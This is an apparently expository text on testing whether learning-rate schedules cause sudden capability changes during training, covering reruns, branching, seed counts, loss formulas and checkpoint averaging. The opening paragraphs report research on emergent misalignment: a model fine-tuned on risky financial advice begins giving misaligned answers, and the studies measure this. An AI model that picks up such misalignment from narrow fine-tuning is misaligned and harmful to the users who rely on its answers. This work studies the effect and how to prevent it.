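Rao and colleagues tried to replicate the transition in the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and also tried the opposite order. One setup used a single rank-1 adapter, and the other used rank-32 adapters throughout the model. To measure behaviour, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had another language model score the answers for alignment and coherence.

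The single adapter's local cosine spiked near step 200 in the first risky phase, but not in the following safe phase or when risky training resumed. The spike also came later than the rise in the rate of misaligned answers, which began soon after risky training started. This comparison is weakened by using the cosine from the single adapter and the behaviour scores from the rank-32 setup, but Rao and colleagues also describe an early rise in misaligned answers with the single adapter.

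The gradient norm was no more reliable. In the rank-32 setup, it spiked near step 200, which Rao and colleagues consider spurious, and again near steps 700 and 1,400, when the training data changed. If the learning-rate schedule also restarted at those two steps, the restarts could have contributed to the later spikes.

Rao and colleagues did not vary the schedule, so their study can't show whether it caused the signal at step 200 or affected its timing. The study does show that a spike in an internal measure can be a poor guide to when behaviour changes.

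The team found a confound in the data, because the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. At first, about 40 safe examples, or five training steps, were enough to remove most of the misalignment, and further risky training didn't bring it back. After the team matched the lengths, risky training could make the model misaligned again, so the recovery had seemed permanent largely because of the difference in length.

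Arnold and Lörch (2025) also studied emergent misalignment and found that the gradient norm peaked before the behaviour changed. Such a peak could be a useful early warning, but the order alone doesn't show that the two are linked. If warmup determines when the gradient norm peaks, the peak may come first only because warmup is short. The case for a link would be stronger if the peak and the change in behaviour moved together when the warmup length changed.

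## How do controlled reruns test the schedule explanation?

A controlled rerun trains the same model again with a different learning-rate schedule and keeps everything else as close to the original as possible. If a schedule event is moved and the sudden change moves by the same amount, the event probably caused it. If the change stays at the same step, the original match in timing was probably a coincidence. If the change moves by some other amount, this suggests that it would have happened anyway and that the schedule only affected its timing.

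### Moving the end of warmup

In the earlier toy run, warmup lasted 1,000 steps, the peak rate was 0.001 and an ability appeared at step 1,300. Suppose a researcher repeats the run with a 2,000-step warmup. If the end of warmup triggers the ability 300 steps later, the ability should appear at step 2,300. If the ability needs a cumulative learning rate of 0.8, it should appear at about step 1,789, according to the onset formula for warmup. If the ability depends on neither the end of warmup nor the cumulative learning rate, it should still appear at step 1,300.

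A change during warmup may instead depend on the current learning rate, as loss spikes often do. In the earlier example, doubling the warmup moved the start of such a spike from step 400 to step 800. A spike that depended on the cumulative learning rate would have moved only to about step 566.

Topollai and Choromanska ran a sharper test by changing the shape of the warmup. They compared three shapes in a 60-million-parameter model to see whether the best warmup length still depended on the length of training. A linear or half-cosine warmup adds half as much to the cumulative learning rate as a constant peak rate would over the same number of steps. A concave warmup, in which the rate rises quickly and then levels off, adds two thirds as much.

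In the toy run, a 1,000-step concave warmup ends at the same step as the original warmup, but an ability that needs a cumulative rate of 0.8 appears at about step 1,133 instead of step 1,300. A 1,500-step concave warmup ends 500 steps later than the original, but the ability still appears at about step 1,299. The researcher can therefore test whether an ability depends on the cumulative rate or on the end of warmup by checking which rerun changes when it appears.

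A rerun can also make the change in learning rate more gradual. In the ImageNet experiments of *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017), training error could spike when the rate was held low for the first five epochs and then jumped to its target. Raising the rate gradually over the same five epochs avoided the spike. Both schedules reached the target rate at the same time, so the abruptness of the jump probably caused the spike, although the gradual schedule also had a higher cumulative rate by then.

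### Holding the rate constant

A run at a constant learning rate has no schedule events, so if the ability still appears, it doesn't need a schedule event to emerge. The timing is harder to interpret because it depends on which rate the researcher chooses.

One option is to hold the learning rate constant at the average of the original schedule. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a study of how to prevent emergent misalignment during fine-tuning, did this in its longer runs. Its one-epoch runs started at 0.000075 and decayed linearly to zero. The longer runs used half that starting rate throughout, so that the total size of the updates in the first epoch would be roughly comparable. Misalignment eventually returned in the longer runs, and decay could not have triggered it because the rate was constant.

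Matching the average learning rate equalizes the cumulative rate only at the end of the epoch. Halfway through, the falling schedule has reached 75% of its total and the constant one only 50%. An ability that requires 60% of the total would appear 37% of the way through the epoch with the falling rate and 60% of the way through with the constant one. A researcher who compares onsets has to allow for that difference.

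### Moving the decay and branching from a checkpoint

In the toy warmup-stable-decay (WSD) run, the learning rate decays from step 8,000 to step 10,000. Suppose an ability appears at step 8,300, when the cumulative learning rate is about 7.78. The researcher can repeat the run with the decay starting at step 6,000, and again with it starting at step 10,000. If decay triggers the ability, it should appear at about step 6,300 in the first rerun and step 10,300 in the second.

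If the ability needs a cumulative learning rate of 7.78, an earlier decay delays it. A run that decays from step 6,000 to 8,000 and then stays at its final rate accumulates only 6.8 by step 10,000, so the ability would not have appeared by then. With the later decay, the ability would appear at about step 8,280, before the decay begins. The two explanations therefore predict shifts in opposite directions.

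The researcher can load the checkpoint from step 8,000, including the optimizer's running averages, and train one branch from it with decay and one without. If only the decayed branch gains the ability, decay is the likely cause. If both gain it, the researcher can't tell from this test whether the schedule affected when the ability appeared, because the cumulative learning rate would reach 7.78 only 20 steps earlier without decay.

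Topollai and Choromanska used branches on a larger scale to check whether the best warmup length before decay was still the best afterwards. They trained a 100-million-parameter model at six peak learning rates, with five warmup lengths for each. They then branched off at steps 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000, and lowered the learning rate linearly to zero over 5,000 steps. Every branch started more than 2,000 steps after warmup ended, so warmup and decay were well separated.

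They completed 128 branches. The best warmup was the same before and after decay in 22 of 30 combinations of peak rate and branching point, and 202 of 223 pairs of warmups kept their order. Where the best warmup changed, it was longer after decay. Choosing the warmup that had been best before decay raised final loss by at most about 0.009. All of these results came from one seed.

These results are about loss, not the appearance of an ability. They also compare the checkpoint before decay with the one 5,000 steps later, so the improvement within a branch includes the benefit of more training. Testing a claimed transition would require comparing the decayed checkpoint with an undecayed one from the same step. The original runs continued at a constant learning rate to step 128,000, so they could provide that undecayed checkpoint for every branching point except the last.

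### Raising the rate again

A researcher can lower the learning rate, wait for the gain and then return to the old rate. On the noisy parabola described earlier, jitter comes back within tens of steps. A gain that came only from reduced jitter should therefore disappear quickly, and the model should match a branch whose rate was never lowered at the same step. If the gain lasts for thousands of steps, it probably didn't come only from reduced jitter. Wen and colleagues raised the rate after two decays and found little lasting increase in loss, but that doesn't show whether a particular ability survives.

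Losing the gain when the learning rate rises again doesn't prove that the model had the ability all along. In the two-layer network that Li, Wei and Ma analysed, a high rate prevented the network from holding certain patterns, so a network might learn something at the low rate and lose it at the high one. A second decay can help show whether the model kept any of what it had learned. If the ability took 1,500 steps to appear after the first decay but only 50 after the second, the model probably kept part of it.

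The table shows what three explanations predict for the toy runs. A coincidence here means that the ability depends on how much text the model has trained on, which the schedule doesn't change.

| Design | The event caused the change | The schedule only set its date | The two coincided |
|---|---|---|---|
| End warmup at step 2,000, not 1,000 | moves from step 1,300 to 2,300 | moves to about step 1,789 | stays at step 1,300 |
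| Constant peak rate from the start | doesn't appear | appears at step 800 | stays at step 1,300 |
| Start decay at step 6,000, not 8,000 | moves from step 8,300 to 6,300 | doesn't appear by step 10,000 | stays at step 8,300 |
| Start decay at step 10,000 | moves to step 10,300 | appears at about step 8,280 | stays at step 8,300 |
| Branch at step 8,000 without decay | doesn't appear | appears at about step 8,280 | stays at step 8,300 |
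| Decay from step 8,000, then raise the rate | appears during decay and may disappear afterwards | appears at step 8,300 and normally survives | appears at step 8,300 and normally survives |

### What has to stay fixed

Both runs need the same initial weights and the same batches in the same order. If a rerun reshuffles the data, a passage that helped trigger the ability may arrive at a different step. Keeping the order also helps expose a cause in the data. If new text enters at step 8,000 and the ability appears at step 8,300 under every schedule, the new text becomes the leading explanation.

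Batch size has to stay the same because it determines how much text the model reads per step and how noisy the gradients are. It can also change how close training is to instability. Cai and colleagues no longer saw edge-of-stability behaviour below a certain batch size, and that threshold rose with the critical batch size, roughly the size beyond which larger batches bring diminishing returns.

Weight decay can change the result as much as the schedule does. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) studied attention sinks, which occur when a language model puts much of its attention on the first token even though that token carries little meaning. Attention heads are the components that weigh how relevant earlier tokens are to the current one, and the paper counted the heads whose average attention to the first token exceeded 0.3. In its 60-million-parameter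 model, 15% of heads met this criterion without weight decay, 18% at a strength of 0.1, 41% at 0.5, and 6% at 2.

Changing the learning-rate schedule also changes the effect of weight decay, even if the weight-decay setting stays the same, because AdamW multiplies that setting by the learning rate. With a longer warmup, for example, weight decay shrinks the weights less in the early steps. If the researcher adjusts the setting to compensate, the rerun changes two settings. It's usually cleaner to leave weight decay alone and record the weight norm in both runs.

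### Checkpoint spacing and seeds

Moving the end of warmup from step 1,000 to step 2,000 moves the onset of the toy ability by only about 489 steps. The checkpoints must be close enough together to distinguish a shift of 489 steps from no shift and from a shift of 1,000. If the researcher estimates each onset as the midpoint between two checkpoints, the measured shift is always a multiple of the checkpoint spacing.

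| Checkpoint spacing | Measured shift if the true shift is 0 | If it is 489 | If it is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 0 | 0 or 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 500 steps | 0 | 0 or 500 | 1,000 |
| 250 steps | 0 | 250 or 500 | 1,000 |
| 100 steps | 0 | 400 or 500 | 1,000 |

With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, as in most of a Pythia run, both onsets fall between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so the shift can't be detected. Checkpoints at multiples of 500 steps show a shift from an estimated step 1,250 to 1,750. But a measured shift of 500 steps is consistent with any true shift between 0 and 1,000, so it barely helps distinguish the explanations. Checkpoints 100 steps apart narrow that range to between 400 and 600. This denser spacing is only necessary around the expected onsets.

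Each schedule needs runs with several seeds because the onset can vary from seed to seed under the same schedule. Suppose the standard deviation of this variation is 200 steps. With one run per schedule, the difference between two onsets has a standard deviation of about 283 steps, so a shift of 489 steps could be noise. With four runs per schedule, the standard deviation of the difference between the average onsets falls to about 141 steps.

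Using the same four seeds under both schedules can reduce the noise further. If seeds with early onsets under one schedule tend to have early onsets under the other, comparing each seed with itself cancels much of the variation. With a correlation of 0.75 between the two sets of onsets, the standard deviation of the average shift falls to about 71 steps.

### The discrete-diffusion control

*Support Before Frequency in Discrete Diffusion* includes a rerun that shows how much schedule details matter. The team trained a 170-million-parameter model on web text, using three seeds under the main schedule and one under the same schedule with a 384-step warmup added, and kept the data and training length the same.

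The table gives the onsets in millions of training tokens, with the range across the three seeds in brackets.

| What the model learned | Main schedule | With added warmup | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tokens can occur | 116.3 (113.0–122.9) | 186.8 | +70.5 |
| The most frequent token | 234.3 (211.4–255.6) | 191.7 | −42.6 |
| How pairs of tokens rank by frequency | 247.4 (240.8–255.6) | 255.6 | +8.2 |

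The first shift is about 12 times the standard deviation between seeds, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its size is also fairly close to what we would expect if onset depended on the cumulative learning rate. At 409,600 tokens per step, a 384-step warmup should delay an onset that comes after it by half the warmup's length, or about 79 million tokens, if the main schedule held its rate constant. The actual delay was 70.5 million tokens.

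In the run with added warmup, warmup ended 72 steps before the model learned which tokens can occur. The three other runs made the same transition sooner and without the end of a warmup, which suggests that the schedule affected only when the transition happened. Someone who saw only the run with added warmup might have attributed the transition to the end of warmup.

The cumulative rate predicts the same 79-million-token delay for the other two measures, but neither was delayed that much. The ranking of pairs came only slightly later, at the top of the earlier range, and the model recovered the most frequent token sooner than in any run with the main schedule. These shifts are about one and two standard deviations, respectively, and a single run can't show whether they are real.

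The definition of the onset may explain part of this. Each onset is the first checkpoint at which a measure has reached 90% of its largest gain within the run. Under the main schedule, accuracy on the most frequent token rose from 0.362 to 0.464, which puts the threshold at about 0.454. If a slower run reached only 0.444 by the end, its threshold would be about 0.436. In a longer run with one seed, this measure peaked at 452 million tokens, beyond the 354 million used for the comparison. A fixed threshold such as 0.45 would compare all schedules at the same accuracy.

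The order of the first two transitions did not reverse, but this is weak evidence because their onsets in the warmup run were only 12 steps apart. All the reported onsets fall on multiples of 12 steps, which suggests that this is also the gap between checkpoints. Another seed could easily reverse the order. The later position of pair ranking is much more certain, because it came 69 million tokens after the model had learned which tokens can occur. A run took only about four minutes of training on eight GPUs, so it would have been practical to run more seeds with the added warmup.

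### Attention sinks and critical periods

Other studies have tested claimed transitions by changing the learning rate. In Gu and colleagues' default run, attention sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Warmup had ended at step 100, so the end of warmup is unlikely to have triggered the sinks directly. Lower learning rates delayed the sinks, which is consistent with the schedule affecting only when they appear.

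But the learning rate also changed how many heads became sinks. Gu and colleagues compared four runs, lengthening training as they lowered the rate to keep the product of rate and steps the same. The share of sink heads fell from 23.4% to 18.2%, 16.8% and 6.3% as the rate fell. If only this product mattered, the shares should have been similar. A researcher who defined the transition as 10% of heads becoming sinks would date it in three runs and conclude that it was missing from the fourth, although some heads had become sinks there too.

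Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, tested whether learning-rate decay could explain an apparent critical period, a stretch of early training in which bad input does lasting damage. They trained image classifiers on blurred CIFAR-10 pictures, then on clear ones for 160 epochs. When the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, final error was much higher, up to three times that of a network trained only on clear pictures.

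The schedule was a serious rival explanation. The learning rate started at 0.05 and fell by 3% per epoch, reaching about 0.008 by epoch 60. A network that first saw clear pictures at that point would train on them with about 16% of the cumulative learning rate that an undisturbed network received. It might have recovered poorly just because its weight updates had become too small.

Achille and colleagues repeated the experiment at a constant learning rate. The critical period remained but lasted longer, so it doesn't require learning-rate decay. The longer duration is harder to interpret because the rerun removed the decay and also lowered the rate to 0.001, a fiftieth of the original starting rate. A constant rate of about 0.01 would have matched the original schedule's cumulative rate over 160 epochs and made the durations easier to compare.

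They also found that networks trained without weight decay had shorter and sharper critical periods, and that stronger weight decay lengthened the periods until training no longer worked properly. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) finds critical periods in much simpler networks, where they depend on the network's depth and the structure of the data. This makes it more plausible that something other than the schedule causes critical periods.

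### When an ability doesn't appear in the rerun

In all these designs, changing the schedule also changes the learning itself, which makes many failed reruns hard to interpret. If an ability doesn't appear without warmup, it may have needed the end of warmup, or the rerun may have trained badly. This is much less of a problem when the ability does appear, because its appearance shows that the missing event wasn't necessary.

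Removing warmup without lowering the peak rate is especially risky. Alimisis and colleagues found that doing so made results significantly worse at a peak rate of 0.01 in a 70-million-parameter model and at 0.003 in a 160-million-parameter model. Topollai and Choromanska found that the shortest warmup that allowed successful training was longer for higher peak rates, larger models and smaller batches. Shortening warmup may therefore be safe in a small test model but not in a larger one. The experiments in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* generally used a cautious 20% warmup to avoid the noisy loss curves described earlier.

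Lengthening warmup is usually safer, but it can also produce artifacts. In some image classifiers, Kalra and Barkeshli saw sharpness spike at the first step and return to normal at the next, with larger spikes for longer warmups. A researcher looking for sudden changes in sharpness might mistake the spike for a transition.

Noise can also make the effect of a longer warmup last long after the warmup ends. Topollai and Choromanska analysed a simple model with a steep direction, which held all the initial error, and a flat one. Noise from random batches moved some of that error into the flat direction, where it shrank slowly. With their settings, a step at the peak learning rate moved about 16 times as much error per unit of error removed as a step at a tenth of that rate. With a 20-step warmup, the loss was higher than without warmup until about step 25, but it then settled at about a quarter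 of the no-warmup level.

If an ability doesn't appear in a rerun, a researcher can still learn something by checking whether the rerun otherwise trained well. The missing ability is more informative if the loss is close to the original run's and unrelated abilities appear on time. If the loss is much higher and the gradients keep spiking, the rerun shows little except that the new schedule was poor. Training for longer also helps, since the ability may only be delayed.

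Several moderate changes to the schedule are a better test than one extreme change. In the toy run, an ability triggered by the end of warmup would appear at steps 800, 1,300, 1,800 and 2,300 with warmups of 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 steps. With the same warmups, an ability that needs a cumulative learning rate of 0.8 would appear at about steps 1,050, 1,300, 1,550 and 1,789. Damage from a bad schedule would be unlikely to produce either pattern.

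Branching makes the comparison even cleaner because both runs share the same history until their schedules separate. It works for warmup as well as decay. From the toy checkpoint at step 1,000, one branch would keep the peak rate of 0.001, while the other would continue the warmup at the same pace until step 1,500. If the end of warmup triggers the ability, the second branch should gain it at step 1,800 rather than step 1,300. If the cumulative rate determines when the ability appears, the second branch should gain it slightly earlier, at about step 1,265. The rate in that branch climbs to 0.0015, so the researcher first has to check that the model can train stably at that level.

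## What can be tested on a run that has already finished?

A researcher who can't rerun the training can still use the run's logs and saved checkpoints to test parts of the explanation that the learning-rate schedule produced a sudden capability change. The weakest checks show only whether the change lines up with the schedule. Stronger checks estimate the effect of the schedule by itself and examine the part of the change it doesn't explain. None of these checks varies the schedule, so they are better at showing that a change goes beyond the schedule's usual effects than at showing what determined its timing.

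### Marking the schedule on the curve

The simplest check is to plot the learning rate under the score curve and mark every schedule event. In *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the team branched off the main run of an 8-billion-parameter model three times and decayed the learning rate in each branch, with the branches ending at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. Scores rose rapidly soon after each decay began. They rose sharply again in the second phase of pre-training, when decay began after about 10 trillion tokens. Four matches between decay and rising scores, so far apart in training, are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

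Most runs have only one or two schedule events, which makes it harder to tell whether a jump near one is a coincidence. Suppose a 10,000-step run has two events, and a researcher counts any jump in the 500 steps after either one as a match. A jump at a random step then has a 10% chance of matching. If four unrelated abilities each jump at a random step, the chance of at least one match is 34%. The researcher should choose the window before looking at the curve.

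The window should extend well past the event, because the loss responds late to changes in the learning rate. In *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024) lowered the learning rate over 100 to 2,000 steps and then raised it again. The loss kept falling for a while after the rate began to rise, and this delay was more pronounced when the rate had fallen more steeply. Changing how much weight Adam's estimate of gradient size gives to past gradients had almost no effect on the delay, and its cause is still unclear.

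### Replotting against the cumulative learning rate

Plotting a score against the cumulative learning rate instead of steps can remove a bend caused by warmup, because a score that grows in proportion to the cumulative rate then follows a straight line. If the bend disappears, the schedule alone could explain it, without any change in how the model learned when warmup ended.

The same replot can mislead during decay. In the toy WSD run, the last 2,000 steps take up 20% of the step axis but only 13% of the cumulative-rate axis. The drop in loss therefore looks steeper after replotting, although much of it comes from reduced jitter. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, found that runs with the same cumulative rate tend to end with similar losses. The remaining gap is roughly proportional to how far the rate has fallen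 from its peak.

Replotting a single run against cumulative learning rate only relabels the axis, but comparing two finished runs of the same model with different schedules provides a test. If an ability appeared at step 1,300 in one run and step 1,789 in the other, but at a cumulative rate of 0.8 in both, the cumulative rate is a plausible explanation of the timing. If the logs include weight norms, the effective learning rate is probably better to sum. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* tests how well it aligns loss curves across several architectures, datasets and optimizers.

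### Plotting the ability against the loss

Another option is to plot each checkpoint's score against its loss instead of against time. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) did this for models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. They evaluated a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens on 12 English and Chinese benchmarks. On each benchmark, checkpoints with the same loss had about the same score, regardless of model size.

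On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On MMLU, C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese version of GSM8K, scores stayed at chance level until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to rise. The threshold remained on MMLU and C-Eval when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct choice instead of accuracy.

This kind of plot can show that the schedule determined when a real ability appeared. Suppose a model reaches a loss of 2.25 at a constant learning rate, and decay then lowers the loss to 2.15. Its MMLU score would start to rise during the decay, when the loss crossed 2.2. If a larger model's score had risen in the same way when it crossed 2.2 at a constant rate, then decay only brought the smaller model to the required loss sooner and was not necessary for the ability.

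A score well above the shared curve suggests that something besides lower loss contributed to the gain. Suppose earlier models scored about 40% at a loss of 2.10 and 50% at 2.00. If decay lowers a new model's loss from 2.10 to 2.00 and its score rises from 40% to 50%, the gain is no larger than its loss would predict. If the score rises to 65% instead, the lower loss doesn't explain 15 points of the gain, and new data is an obvious possible cause. The comparison needs a second model that reached the same loss without decay, since a run with steadily falling loss passes each value only once. It also needs the same tokenizer and evaluation text for every model, because otherwise the losses aren't comparable.

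How far a model must be from the curve before the gap means anything is less clear, because later work has found exceptions:

- *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* found that late checkpoints of OLMo-1B typically beat earlier checkpoints of the larger OLMo-7B with the same loss.
- *Don't Pay Attention* (2025) trained Avey, an alternative to attention-based models, on 10 billion tokens with two schedules. The constant-rate model had a loss of 3.308 and scored slightly better than the cosine model, whose loss was 3.218.
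- *Nexus* (2026) compares its training method with ordinary AdamW in 3-billion-parameter models. Under a cosine schedule the losses were 1.528 and 1.526, but the Nexus model did substantially better on downstream tests. The same pattern appeared under WSD.

The Avey result is the biggest problem for this use of the plot, because only the schedule differed and the model with the higher loss did better. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also found that more decay generally lowered the loss but didn't always improve scores. A score a few points off the curve is therefore weak evidence that anything other than the schedule caused the difference.

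### Comparing the loss with a predicted curve

A formula that takes the schedule as its input can predict how much the loss should drop during decay. Tissue and colleagues propose

L(s) = L₀ + A × S₁^(−α) − C × S₂

where L(s) is the loss at step s. L₀ is the level that the loss approaches after very long training at a constant rate. S₁ is the cumulative learning rate, so the second term shrinks as training accumulates. S₂ measures how much the rate has fallen and how long ago:

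m(i) = λ × m(i − 1) + η(i − 1) − η(i)

S₂ = m(1) + m(2) + … + m(s)

Here λ is a memory factor, set to 0.999. Each cut in the learning rate adds to m, and this contribution fades by 0.1% per step, so the cut keeps lowering the loss for a thousand steps or more. A rise in the learning rate makes m smaller or negative, which raises the loss.

They fitted the formula to two 20,000-step runs of a 594-million-parameter model, one with a constant rate and one with cosine decay:

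L(s) = 2.628 + 0.429 × S₁^(−0.550) − 0.411 × S₂

The fitted formula then predicted the loss in 60,000-step runs with schedules it hadn't been fitted to. The mean error was about 0.2%, or roughly 0.005 at a loss of 2.7.

To see how a transition would show up, suppose the learning rate stays at 0.0002 for 50,000 steps and then falls linearly to zero over the next 10,000. The predicted losses below come from the fitted formula, and the observed losses are invented.

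| Step | Predicted loss | Observed loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42,000 | 2.761 | 2.761 | 0.000 |
| 44,000 | 2.758 | 2.757 | −0.001 |
| 46,000 | 2.755 | 2.755 | 0.000 |
| 48,000 | 2.752 | 2.753 | +0.001 |
| 50,000 | 2.749 | 2.748 | −0.001 |
| 52,000 | 2.737 | 2.737 | 0.000 |
| 54,000 | 2.720 | 2.721 | +0.001 |
| 56,000 | 2.703 | 2.702 | −0.001 |
| 58,000 | 2.685 | 2.665 | −0.020 |
| 60,000 | 2.669 | 2.648 | −0.021 |

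After a flat stretch, the loss drops by 0.100 during the decay. The formula predicts 0.080 of that drop, almost all of it from the S₂ term. The remaining 0.020 is the evidence of a transition. It appears between steps 56,000 and 58,000 and is about four times the typical error. A much smaller drop can be equally good evidence when the learning rate is constant. Between steps 20,000 and 21,000, the formula predicts a drop of 0.005, so an observed drop of 0.025 would also leave 0.020 unexplained.

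The unexplained part should appear suddenly and then persist. If it grows slowly throughout the decay, the formula probably has the wrong shape for that run. Luo and colleagues found this problem with Tissue's formula: after an abrupt cut in the learning rate, the benefit levelled off more slowly than the formula's exponential term allows. Their multi-power law replaces the exponential with a power law. Its mean absolute error for a 400-million-parameter model was 0.0053, compared with 0.0071 for Tissue's formula. Changing only the random seed shifted the final loss by about 0.001 in a smaller model. A departure that appears under one formula but not the other is weak evidence of a sudden change.

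Both groups fitted their formulas to single loss curves from public models, including BLOOM-176B and OLMo 7B, so the method can be used when only one run is available. However, a formula fitted to the entire curve may also fit part of the transition, making it harder to detect. It's safer to leave the part with the suspected transition out of the fit, or to fit the formula to other runs of the same model.

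A change in the data mix can also change the size of the decay effect. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) uses a version of Tissue's S₂ with a shorter memory and finds that the benefit of decay for text loss depends on how much text is in the mix. A value of C fitted to an earlier mix may therefore be wrong if the mix changes when the decay starts.

If the logs are too sparse to fit a formula, a fixed correction may be the best available. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that decay improved the loss by a nearly constant 2.45%. At a loss of 2.749, that would be a drop of 0.067, which is not far from the 0.080 in the example. However, the 2.45% comes from a different kind of language model.

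These formulas are little help with warmup. Tissue and colleagues calculate S₁ and S₂ as if the learning rate had been at its peak from the first step, and Luo and colleagues assume a fixed warmup and ignore how the rate changes within it. A sudden change in a narrow ability can also be too small to detect in the overall loss. If a transition lowers the loss from 4 to 1 on one token in a thousand, the average falls by only 0.003, which is within the formulas' typical error. A researcher could fit the formula to the loss on those tokens alone, but would need to check its accuracy again, because the published errors are for average loss.

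### Change-point detection

Change-point algorithms estimate the training steps at which a series changes. CUSUM adds up deviations from an average and detects a turn in the running total. PELT divides the series into segments, balancing how well they fit against a penalty for each extra break. In their basic forms, both detect shifts between constant levels, so they can also flag a steady trend or a bend caused by the schedule as a change.

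When the algorithm divides the predicted losses in the table into two constant levels, it places the break after step 54,000, although the predicted curve has no transition and the learning-rate decay began 4,000 steps earlier. It places the break at the same step in the observed losses, which do have a transition, but after step 56,000. When it is run on the differences instead, it finds the break after step 56,000.

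*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) applies change-point methods to checkpoints of OPT, an open language model. It tracks the difference in perplexity between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and interprets a detected break as a qualitative transition in the model's ability to tell them apart. The algorithm can show only that the measurements changed, so this interpretation must still be checked against the learning-rate schedule.

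Uneven checkpoint spacing adds another complication. *The Ignition Index* (2026) applied PELT to 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and found a break at step 256 in a measure that reflects how steeply a classifier's accuracy rises through the model's layers. The measure averaged 39.57 before the break and 66.02 from then on. The first segment covers 128 steps and the second almost the entire run of 143,000. An algorithm that uses only the order of the checkpoints treats the 128 steps between two early checkpoints the same as the 79,000 steps between the last two.

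The learning rate makes this spacing even more uneven. Each time the step count doubles, the cumulative learning rate quadruples during a linear warmup but only about doubles at a constant rate well after warmup. A measure that follows the cumulative rate can therefore change faster between early checkpoints without any transition. One remedy is to give the algorithm the known schedule events and the expected curve between them, then test whether the fit improves enough to justify another break.

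### Averaging nearby checkpoints

Averaging the weights of several checkpoints has a similar effect to decaying the learning rate, because random displacements in opposite directions cancel. If one checkpoint is 0.3 to the right of the minimum and another is 0.3 to the left, their average is at the minimum. On a parabola, averaging n checkpoints with unrelated displacements divides the excess loss by n. On the earlier noisy parabola, averaging ten such checkpoints at a learning rate of 0.1 would lower the excess loss from 0.026 to 0.0026, about as much as decaying the rate to 0.01 does.

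The checkpoints have to be far enough apart for the displacements to be unrelated. On that parabola, 50 steps are plenty, but in a direction with a hundredth of the curvature, checkpoints 50 steps apart still have a correlation of about 0.95, so averaging them cancels little of the displacement. Wider spacing reaches further back in training, so the average misses some of the latest progress. With ten checkpoints spaced 1,000 steps apart, the average is centred 4,500 steps before the last one.

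*Nemotron 3 Super* reports a 2-to-4-point gain from averaging, based on the best result from three window lengths at each checkpoint. Picking the best of three noisy scores inflates the gain slightly. If each score had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best would be about 0.4 points too high on average, which is too little to explain the gain.

If averaging and decay remove the same noise, doing both should add little. *WSM* tested this in two ways. The first was to average checkpoints from within decays that began at 4, 6, 8 and 10 trillion tokens. The second was to average four checkpoints from between 9.8 and 10 trillion tokens, then train the averaged model with a decaying learning rate. Neither improved on decay alone, although the second started out ahead.

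If an average of checkpoints from before the decay already has the ability, then the ability required neither training at a low learning rate nor any data introduced with the decay, since none of those checkpoints had seen that data. The researcher can repeat the average at earlier points to date the ability more accurately. For example, if an ability seems to appear at step 8,300, just after decay starts, but averaged models have it from step 6,000, the researcher should look for the cause in the steps before 6,000. The schedule may still have influenced that earlier date through the cumulative learning rate.

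If the averaged model lacks the ability, the conclusion is less certain, because the original model may have learned it during decay, or the average may have used too few checkpoints or missed recent progress. All the checkpoints should come from before the decay, since averaging weights from both sides of a transition may work badly. It also helps to check that the averaged model's other scores improve as they normally do with decay. If they don't, the ability may be missing only because the averaging failed.

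### Comparing with a control on the same schedule

Another approach is to subtract the change in a control that went through the same schedule. Economists call one version difference-in-differences. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used it to estimate how much Pythia models memorise the text they train on. For a batch trained on at step g and evaluated at a later checkpoint c, the estimate is

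(score of batch at c − score of batch before g) − (score of unseen text at c − score of unseen text before g)

The score is the log-probability the model assigns to the text. Suppose it rises from −5,000 to −4,940 for the batch and from −5,010 to −4,970 for unseen text. The batch's score rose by 60 and the unseen text's by 40, so the estimated memorisation is the difference, 20. If a falling learning rate improved both scores by the same amount, the subtraction removes that improvement.

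The estimate depends on two assumptions. The first, called parallel trends, is that the batch's score would have changed by the same amount as the score of unseen text if the model had not trained on the batch. The second is that training on the batch has no effect before it happens. Both are reasonable for randomly shuffled text. Lesci and colleagues sampled about 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 unseen ones and tracked them every 1,000 steps up to step 95,000.

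Larger models memorised more and for longer. Memorisation measured soon after training on a text was stronger early in the run and tracked the cosine learning rate. By step 95,000, the model had forgotten many of the earlier batches and remembered the most recent ones best. Lesci and colleagues suggest that at a higher learning rate, the model stores new text more strongly but also overwrites more of the older text. This explanation is untested. The model also had the least time to forget the last batches, which could also explain why it remembered them best.

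Subtracting the control removes only the schedule effects that both groups share. The schedule can also change how strongly the model memorises each batch, and unseen text does not control for that. The estimate of 20 is therefore the effect of training on that batch at that learning rate, and might have been different at another point in the schedule.

Parallel trends are much harder to justify for abilities. During decay in the second phase of LLM-jp-4, scores rose especially strongly on GSM8K and on BBH_COT, a set of reasoning tasks that the model solves by writing out its steps. Suppose GSM8K rises by 20 points during a decay and a set of easier tests rises by 5. Subtracting gives 15 points, but GSM8K may just respond more strongly to decay.

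Earlier decays of the same model can help check this. If GSM8K also rose by 14 points more than the easier tests in an earlier decay, only 1 of the 15 points needs another explanation. If the run has only one decay, the next best control is another model trained with the same schedule on different data, but then the estimate describes the effect of the data.

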